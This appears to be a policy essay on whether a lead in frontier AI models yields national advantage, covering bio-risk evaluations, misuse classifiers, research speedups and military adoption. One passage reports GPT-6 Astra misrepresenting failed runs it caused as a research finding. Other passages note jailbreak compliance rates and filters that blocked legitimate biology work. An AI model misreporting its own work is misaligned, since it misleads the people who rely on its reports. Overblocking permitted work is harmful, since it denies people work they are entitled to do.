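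Evaluators also have to be believable, and a foreign government has little reason to accept a developer's word that a model is safe. Amazon tested its own model, and the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the Massachusetts trial, although the funders had no authority over its design. The UK's AI Security Institute has a team for chemical and biological risks that shares its findings with leading companies and allied governments, according to the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). A state without the best models can still be good at judging them, but few are at present. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found most better prepared in their institutions than in technical safety and evaluation.

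Good evidence also takes about as long to gather as a lead lasts. The Massachusetts trial began in late June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results nearly eight months later, in mid-February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still at work. If a lead lasts three to eight months, a rival could match the models in the trial by the time the results came out. The leader can use the time better if it has laboratories, participants and graders in place before the model is ready. That preparation depends more on planning and money than on having a better model.

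### Finding a few dangerous users among millions

Developers can also use AI to look for dangerous users. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff first spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its employees could see. Anthropic could not have written this list alone, however good its model was. It turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the correct labels. The arrangement protected both the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of users' conversations.

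The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. From these figures we can work out h, the share of the test prompts that were harmful. The only errors were the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts that it missed, so

1 − 0.052 × h = 0.962

and h is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test was harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million seek help with a nuclear weapon. The share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful is

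d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate (0.948), r is the share of all conversations that are harmful (0.00001) and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows how much depends on f.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
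| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Anthropic's test was too small to distinguish between these rows. If it used 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would get all 80 right about 45 percent of the time. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a company that automatically banned everyone the classifier flagged would ban about 100 innocent people for each guilty one, so people still need to review what it flags.

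When Anthropic deployed the classifier, it falsely flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that turned out to concern news from the Middle East. A second AI system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly classified them as harmless. If a second check like this dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms in the 0.1 percent row and kept 95 percent of the real cases, about 10 harmless and 9 harmful conversations would remain, few enough for an expert to read.

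A better model might well make fewer mistakes, but even if it cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong. In this example, a second check and a human reviewer help more than several months of model progress are likely to.

Safeguards can also block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the number of biology conversations Fable 5 blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic continued to block conversations in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

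Intent is hard to judge even from a full conversation. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported a biological weapon. A vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker might ask some of the same questions, and an investigator may be unable to tell them apart without knowing who employs them and what they have bought. Governments can find this out more easily than AI companies.

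State weapons programmes are harder to monitor than chatbot users because they can keep their work off foreign servers. AI can still help inspectors sort through evidence. According to CSIS, the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring its use to analyse satellite images and the data the agency collects to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. A better model may help inspectors spot a suspicious building sooner, but they would still need to go inside.

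### Whether a lead protects the leader

An American developer's safeguards protect only against misuse of its own models. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a few months on general and cyber tests. If they do the same in biology, an attacker will soon be able to download a model as capable as the one Anthropic restricts. The leader would then face the same threat as everyone else, regardless of who developed the capability first.

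Anthropic's classifiers cannot monitor what a person asks an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the model's developer cannot see these requests either. They add that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which for now limits this danger mainly to attackers with substantial resources.

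A lead gives the leader some warning, provided it uses the time to prepare. It would help, for example, if companies that make custom DNA screened what their customers order. The US government published a framework for this screening in 2023, but according to CSIS, an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. That delay is longer than the American lead. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also recommends screening, because AI agents may bypass the safeguards in specialised biology software.

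Open-weight models also change how developers judge their own new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk from a new model, Beam, as limited because what it adds is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". This comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if attackers already have one just as useful, but over many releases it can hide a large change. If each of ten models in turn adds 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and developers worry only about additions of 2 points or more, none of the models will concern them, but the chance will have risen by 10 points. A comparison with people who have only the internet, as in both trials above, would show the full increase.

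### American and Chinese safeguards

Chinese models still refuse less in biology than American ones. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the detail may have been useless. It also tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place, which an attacker with the weights could remove. Anyone could do the same to an American open-weight model, so whether a model is open matters more here than whether it is Chinese.

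The familiar finding that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak comes from an older model and no longer describes Chinese models in general. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. These were different tests, so the results do not measure progress precisely.

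DeepSeek now also has a published outside safety assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared in November. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI, an independent Chinese organisation, designed and ran the tests, and it says that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The fee did not depend on the results. The assessment was more independent than Amazon's testing of its own model, although a company that pays for an assessment still chooses who does it.

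In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, with red marking unacceptable risk. None of the models it covered was in the red zone, but the researchers could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Those models are now more than a year old, so the assessment is mainly useful as a baseline and is weak evidence about the models people can download today.

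Concordia AI and Z.ai have since adapted this approach to open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should act on warning signs earlier when they plan to release a model's weights, because they will no longer be able to monitor users or change the model's filters. Qiao and colleagues, two of whom work at Chinese institutions, also call for testing dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. These proposals show that leading Chinese experts and at least one developer accept much the same procedure as their American counterparts, but not that Chinese developers follow it. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2.

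American developers generally publish more, but outsiders have trouble comparing what they publish. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and formats, and that European rules leave them wide discretion. Anthropic's CB-1, Amazon's 10 percent rule and the Shanghai laboratory's yellow zone measure different things, so a government cannot use them to tell which country's models are safer.

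### Why nuclear weapons are different

If safeguards on models fail, physical barriers may still stop an attack, and these vary a great deal between fields. A rough formula for an attacker's chance of success is

P = k × s × m

where k is the chance of having the right knowledge, s is the chance of having enough practical skill and m is the chance of getting the materials. Suppose that AI raises k from 0.2 to 0.8 and that s is 0.1. If m is 0.5, as it might be for some biological threats, P rises from 1 to 4 percent. If m is 0.001, as it might be for a nuclear weapon, P rises from 0.002 to 0.008 percent. The chance quadruples in both cases, but the increase is 500 times as large in the biological one. The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the possibility that AI could also help with s and m.

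The Frontier Model Forum's nuclear experts also say that a terrorist's main obstacle is getting weapons-grade material, which governments protect with several independent layers of guards, barriers and alarms. They therefore suggest that testing the security of nuclear sites may do more good than testing models for nuclear knowledge. They also think that AI could help someone plan a theft, find weak points by piecing together public information or deceive the staff. In Amazon's nuclear scenario, which involved smuggling material across a border, the model gave no significant uplift.

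Controlling materials is less effective in biology, because living things can multiply and many laboratories have legitimate reasons to handle them. Screening DNA orders is the closest equivalent to locking up uranium, but it depends on private companies, and attackers can look for one that doesn't screen. A model's knowledge and the safeguards on it therefore matter more in biology.

States are the main exception to this reassuring assessment of nuclear risk. A government with reactors, engineers and its own nuclear fuel has already overcome the barriers that stop terrorists. CSIS cites research by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could help such a state with the remaining technical problems and perhaps make a secret programme harder to detect. The state could use a downloaded model some months behind the frontier, and no American company would see its questions. Inspectors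 who measure and seal its nuclear material would have a better chance of detecting the programme than an AI company would.

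## What a better model adds in research

A better model may be worth most in research, including research to solve the technical problems of a secret weapons programme. AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one, and faster progress in physics, chemistry or medicine could turn a lead in models into new weapons, materials or drugs. A speedup in AI research is weak evidence that other science will speed up as well, because AI research needs little besides chips, electricity and people, while most other science also needs laboratories, factories and trials.

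### How compute becomes speed

A developer with more compute can run more experiments at once and put more AI agents to work as researchers. Parrack suggests that a leading American company, with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, might do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. A simple formula connects the two figures:

speed = compute^λ

Speed and compute are both ratios to the rival's, and λ (lambda) measures how well extra compute turns into speed. Parrack's figures give

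λ = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If American companies pooled the country's whole ninefold advantage, their research would be about three times as fast as China's. In practice they compete, and repeat much of each other's work. If four of them each had a quarter of the American compute and China pooled all of its own, each American company would be only about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project.

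| λ | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Speed with 9 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 9 |

λ would be 1 if researchers could run all their experiments at the same time. It is lower if each experiment depends on the result of the last one, or if a large training run takes months whatever else the company does. It also depends on who chooses the experiments, because a team with more chips than good ideas will spend the extra compute on experiments that were not worth running. Parrack's 1.9 is a rough estimate, and the table shows how much depends on it.

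A better model works like extra compute in this formula. If the leader's agents got twice as much research out of each chip, its ninefold compute advantage would effectively become eighteenfold, but its research speed would rise only from about 3.1 to about 4.4 times the rival's.

### Whether the lead keeps growing

Even if the leader always does research three times as fast as the follower, its lead may stop growing, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement to a model takes 1 unit of research and each further improvement of the same size takes twice as much as the one before. The follower does 1 unit a year and the leader does 3. After t years, the follower has made log₂(1 + t) improvements and the leader log₂(1 + 3t).

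| Years | Follower's improvements | Leader's improvements | Lead | Lead if ideas did not get harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 21 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 42 |

The lead never exceeds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 improvements. It still grows when measured in years, since a follower that copied nothing would not reach the leader's year-5 level until year 15. But the leader would gain hardly any additional capability in that extra time.

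AI research differs from most other research in that its product can help with the next round. Suppose that each improvement also makes research f times as fast. Each one then takes 2/f times as long as the last. If f is 1.5, every improvement takes a third longer than the one before and progress slows down. If f is 2.5, every improvement takes 20 percent less time. A leader whose first improvement took four months would in theory finish an endless series of them in

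4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

and a follower working at a third of the speed would need 60. Real progress would run into some limit before then, but the leader might be far ahead by that time. When better algorithms drive such a process without any new chips, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion.

One difficulty for this idea is that some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A company with no new chips would miss most of that benefit, so progress from years when compute was growing quickly may overstate what software can do alone. Davidson accepts the point but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure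 their algorithmic progress every few months. The think tank IFP considers it possible that even fully automated AI research would only keep capabilities growing at their present rate.

Copying also limits the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. By the same reasoning, faster American research should speed up Chinese research. The gap between the two countries' models has stayed at a few months despite the large American advantage in compute. Either copying has cancelled most of the advantage in speed, or λ is lower than Parrack thinks.

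### Agents in the companies' own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents help the company's researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that, of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23 percent without human intervention in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The researchers also changed which tasks they assigned, so the increases may reflect better choices of task as well as better models.

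An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if people catch its failures cheaply. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that the person redoes every failed task from scratch. The average time per task, in hours, is

0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3

The average is 2.8 hours at the March success rate and 2.1 at the October rate, so agents made the work about 7 percent faster in March and 41 percent faster in October. A company whose agents were seven months behind OpenAI's would therefore take about a third longer on such tasks. But if checking took an hour and a half, the October average would be 3.1 hours, and people would be faster working alone. Oversight complements the better model here, because the time the model saves depends on how quickly someone can tell whether its work is right.

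Agents' success rates vary greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Researchers complained to OpenAI about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

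### A faster fall in loss

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its best model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterward.

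AI agents may have contributed to this, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research, along with spare compute, in quick succession. If so, progress would slow again once the backlog was gone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which is consistent with a long delay, though he adds that OpenAI's sample of unseen text was small.

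Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that losses are hard to compare across companies, which train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Loss is therefore a poor measure of one country's lead over another.

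General tests did not show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

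The most direct evidence on speed comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a METR team examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The Rundown AI puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions, so outsiders cannot check much of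 this.

The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same change in training later. METR's team partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. AI probably does speed up Anthropic's research now, but these figures cannot show precisely by how much.

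### Why the models still fail as employees

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that staff grade the results as they would a colleague's work, and that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task. The best two models averaged 65 percent in October. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

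*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index, met the standard for employees on any of the tasks. A country could therefore have the best model on a general index and still need people to finish its research. The test is somewhat harsh on AI, though, because Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do well enough.

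OpenAI's agents can complete nearly half of OpenAI's tasks while similar models fail all of Epoch AI's, because OpenAI counts single tasks that a researcher has defined and chosen to hand over. Epoch AI expects finished work, which includes deciding what matters. If a project consisted of four tasks and an agent had a 46 percent chance of completing each independently, it would complete all four only about 4 percent of the time. In a company, people correct mistakes along the way, so agents that could not replace a researcher may still help one find a better training method. A better method will make the next model's loss fall faster whether a person or an agent found it.

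AI can sometimes handle open-ended projects. IFP describes an Anthropic experiment on an unsolved AI safety problem in which the company's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent, each in five to seven days. A clear measure of success probably helped the models, and two people are a small comparison group.

### From a discovery to a weapon

In the submarine example from Pruet and colleagues, a tenfold speedup in undersea sensing research makes a fleet out of date before it is complete. When the last submarine first deploys, the science would already be about fifty years beyond the level that navies had expected by the end of that submarine's service.

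Such sensors might be built with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Superconducting sensors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, and ones that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. When Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026, AI had shown promise in the search for better superconductors but had produced no confirmed breakthrough. Even after a breakthrough, someone would have to make the material in bulk, test the sensors at sea and install them across an ocean.

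Suppose a new sensor network normally takes 4 years of theory and design, 6 years of experiments and sea trials, and 10 years of production and installation.

| What AI speeds up | Total time | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 1 |
| Theory and design, by 10 times | 16.4 years | 1.2 |
| Also experiments and trials, by 2 times | 13.4 years | 1.5 |
| Also production and installation, by 2 times | 8.4 years | 2.4 |

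In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a tenfold speedup in design brings the network forward by less than four years. AI might save more time if its designs needed fewer experiments, or if it found a sensor that existing factories could make. But speeding up the whole process tenfold would also require faster trials and factories.

Mathematics has none of these delays. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly the same distance apart. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make many attempts and keep one that works. Pruet and colleagues conclude from successes in games, image recognition and similar fields that deep learning will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough compute and data.

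Proofs in ordinary prose still take work to check. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results in October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. For a state, the most valuable result might be a new way to break encryption, which Pruet and colleagues list among the discoveries that could upset deterrence. It would need no factory or sea trial, so a lead in models may turn into power fastest through codebreaking.

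AI's effect on experimental science is harder to judge. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and called for large studies. The Massachusetts laboratory trial is one careful measurement, but it tested novices rather than professional scientists. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science programme, says in OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026) that researchers increasingly use its models and that results are "starting to show up across fields". But growing use is a poor measure of discovery, since scientists may use a tool for writing and coding without finding anything new.

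Expectations for AI in research differ widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold speedup as in the submarine example. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues also quote, warn that AI could slow science down. If it makes good predictions from a wrong theory, scientists may keep the theory for longer. Ancient astronomers could similarly predict the planets' positions fairly well while believing that everything circled the Earth.

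In November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. A week later, in an announcement about the mission, NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities for ideas to help it develop nuclear weapons faster and improve its work against their spread. It asked how to build and run AI in classified settings and how to prepare its data for training. Even in the country with the best models, a weapons agency needed secure computers and usable data before it could get much from them. The announcement covers only aims, so it is not evidence that AI has made weapons research faster.

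### Who keeps the gain

If scientists publish a discovery, rivals can use it too, and one that is better at manufacturing may gain more than the state that made the discovery. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". He also credits the United States with attracting many talented AI researchers from China, partly because they get more compute there. In the sensor example, suppose Americans discovered the material and took ten years to produce and install the network. If China learned of the discovery eight months later but needed only six years for the same work, it would finish more than three years before the United States.

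Secrecy might preserve the gain, but perhaps not for long. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it secret for years before others published the idea. Pruet and colleagues point out that a clever enough person or AI can in principle rediscover any such fact about the physical world without spying. If a discovery took only thought and computing, a rival whose models were eight months behind might make it about eight months later, provided it was looking. A discovery that depended on rare equipment or years of experiments would be harder to repeat.

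A state that keeps a discovery secret also has to develop it without help from most of the world's scientists and companies. The United States can do this better than most. According to Pruet and colleagues, it spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development in 2016, over seven times the combined spending of all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A small state that discovered a new explosive or sensor with a rented model might have to share it with a larger ally to use it.

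Germany's development of the Haber-Bosch process in the early twentieth century shows what a country can gain when it has both the science and the industry. The process turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which factories can use to make fertiliser and explosives. It made Germany less dependent on imported saltpetre, but only because German engineers also learned to run it at high pressure on an industrial scale. Pat Fitch, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Pruet and colleagues that a country that quietly used AI to put fusion energy on the grid or develop a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". That country would also need to build the power stations or the cars.

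## From the best model to usable national power

Before an armed force or a ministry can rely on a new model, engineers have to install it on secure computers and connect it to data, officials have to approve it, and staff have to learn when to trust it. If this takes longer than the lead lasts, a rival with a weaker model may benefit first.

### The steps of adoption

Suppose a developer releases a model that is unusually good at summarising intelligence reports. A defence ministry first needs somewhere to run it, since top-secret work has to stay on networks with no link to the internet. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its isolated cloud for top-secret American work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

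The model then needs data, which often sits in separate systems whose owners may not want to share it. In May 2021 the Pentagon told the armed services to keep catalogues of their data and how to access it. In January 2026 the Department of War ordered them to hand over their current catalogues within 30 days. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, adds that officials who deny a request for data must justify the denial within seven days. These deadlines suggest that the 2021 order had not worked well.

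Next, testers check the model's security and accuracy, and an official accredits it, accepting the remaining risk and allowing the model onto a network. In June 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would soon be available for sensitive but unclassified work. It arrived on August 31, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was nearly eight months after the Pentagon set a target of fielding new models within 30 days of their release. Approving a new supplier probably takes longer than approving a new version from an existing one, so the target may still be realistic for Google's Gemini, which was already on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

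The timetable for classified networks is less clear. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run AI on its secret and more highly classified networks. It did not say when the models would be available, and some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

Staff also need training, and the force needs doctrine, an agreed way of fighting. Doctrine covers who may act on the model's output and what to do if the model stops working. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, points out that most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud under its Pentagon contract, so troops cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI for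 places with poor communications, which is at an early stage.

Daily use comes last and is hard to measure. About 3 million military and civilian workers can use GenAI.mil (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). More than 2 million used it in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), but about half a million, or one in six of those with access, are heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

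Earlier counts may have exaggerated daily use. In May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported that 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. That averages roughly 15 to 75 prompts per person, or one every two to ten days, although many users had joined late. Six weeks later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users, but that figure may have included everyone who had ever tried the platform. The department also said that staff were cutting many tasks "from months to days", but it published no measurements. Officials have boasted of using AI to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

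### Weeks or years

Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that a government can deploy a new model capability "in weeks, not years". Its examples were autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating drone swarms. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms.

Anthropic's claim fits cybersecurity best. In April 2026, the month Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox than it had in all of 2025. By May 1, Breaking Defense had reported that the National Security Agency was said to be using Mythos, even though the administration had tried to ban Anthropic from government work. Security specialists already have the code, the tools and the skill to check whether a reported flaw is real, so they need little besides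 the model.

The evidence for targeting and drone swarms is much thinner. Anthropic says the Chinese armed forces are using DeepSeek models to coordinate uncrewed vehicles, but it gives no figures for how long this took to set up or how well it works.

The Cipher Brief quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, in support of the slower view. He thinks the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". Battlefield AI needs clean data, clear authority, auditable records and someone accountable for mistakes, and most programmes get stuck on these requirements. Estes adds that once models are good enough, a three-month lead can disappear if the other side is better at deploying them.

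The Cipher Brief is less convincing when it claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its armed forces "tomorrow" while the United States must first pass a bill. The Pentagon brought in its eight companies by agreement, and one of the publication's Chinese examples, DeepSeek's role in military health care, is far removed from combat. The two estimates are compatible if experts can use a new model for cyber work within weeks but an army needs years to rebuild its command systems and weapons around one.

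### When the follower gets there first

A simple formula shows how adoption can reverse a lead:

lead in use = d + f − l

Here d is the leader's lead in models, f is the time the follower takes to adopt a model, and l is the time the leader takes. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead but needs 24 months to adopt a model, while the follower needs 12. The leader gets the model in month 0 and starts using it in month 24. The follower gets an equally good one in month 8 and starts using it in month 20. The lead in use is 8 + 12 − 24 = −4, so the follower is four months ahead. The table shows other cases, all with a follower that needs 12 months.

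| Leader's adoption time | 3-month lead in models | 8-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | −9 | −4 | 12 |
| 18 months | −3 | 2 | 18 |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 | 24 |

If both sides keep updating at the speeds in the main example, the follower will always have the better model in service. At the rate of progress CAISI measured in spring 2026, a four-month gap equals about 230 points on its scale, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 3.5. If the leader's model in service had an even chance of solving a task, the follower's would succeed 78 percent of the time.

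These adoption times are invented, and the documented delays above are all American, so the example does not predict how China would do. Adoption also gets faster with practice, because a ministry that has built a secure data centre and connected its databases does not have to repeat that work for the next model. If the leader could put each new model into service within a month, even a follower that updated instantly would be seven months behind. This is the best argument for the Pentagon's 30-day target, although each new model may make different mistakes, which users would have to learn.

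### How earlier great powers rose

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries won earlier economic contests by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, and that who invented them mattered much less. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in many industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Ding thinks countries spread these technologies successfully when their schools and training programmes produce many competent engineers, even if another country has the most brilliant inventors.

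He examines three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, machines spread more widely in Britain than elsewhere. Trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes taught engineering in evening lectures.
- In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries.
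- In the third, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Japan is the most useful test of whether power goes to the country that dominates the leading industries. If it did, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. Ding also compares software skills and computer use across a larger group of countries, so his argument does not depend on the historical cases alone.

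Other scholars have questioned both the cases and their relevance to AI. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, David Kang explains Japan's case differently, arguing that its population was too small and its governments avoided economic reforms. Ding counters that Japan was a serious challenger because its economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, whereas China's is now at about 65 percent. Both explanations fit the outcome, and three industrial revolutions are too few to show which is right.

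Daniel Drezner objects that it is hard to predict which technologies will be general-purpose. He adds that such technologies spread too slowly for Ding's theory to be much help to politicians. If AI took 30 years to transform an economy, an eight-month head start would be about 2 percent of that time. On this timescale, training engineers would matter far more than having this year's best model.

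### Whether AI can install itself

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in their review whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it could drive its own spread. Unlike a steam engine, which could not train mechanics, an AI agent can coach a new user, write code to connect two databases and clean up old records. The Department of War says Pentagon staff set up hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in its first five months, which suggests that building simple tools no longer takes a specialist team.

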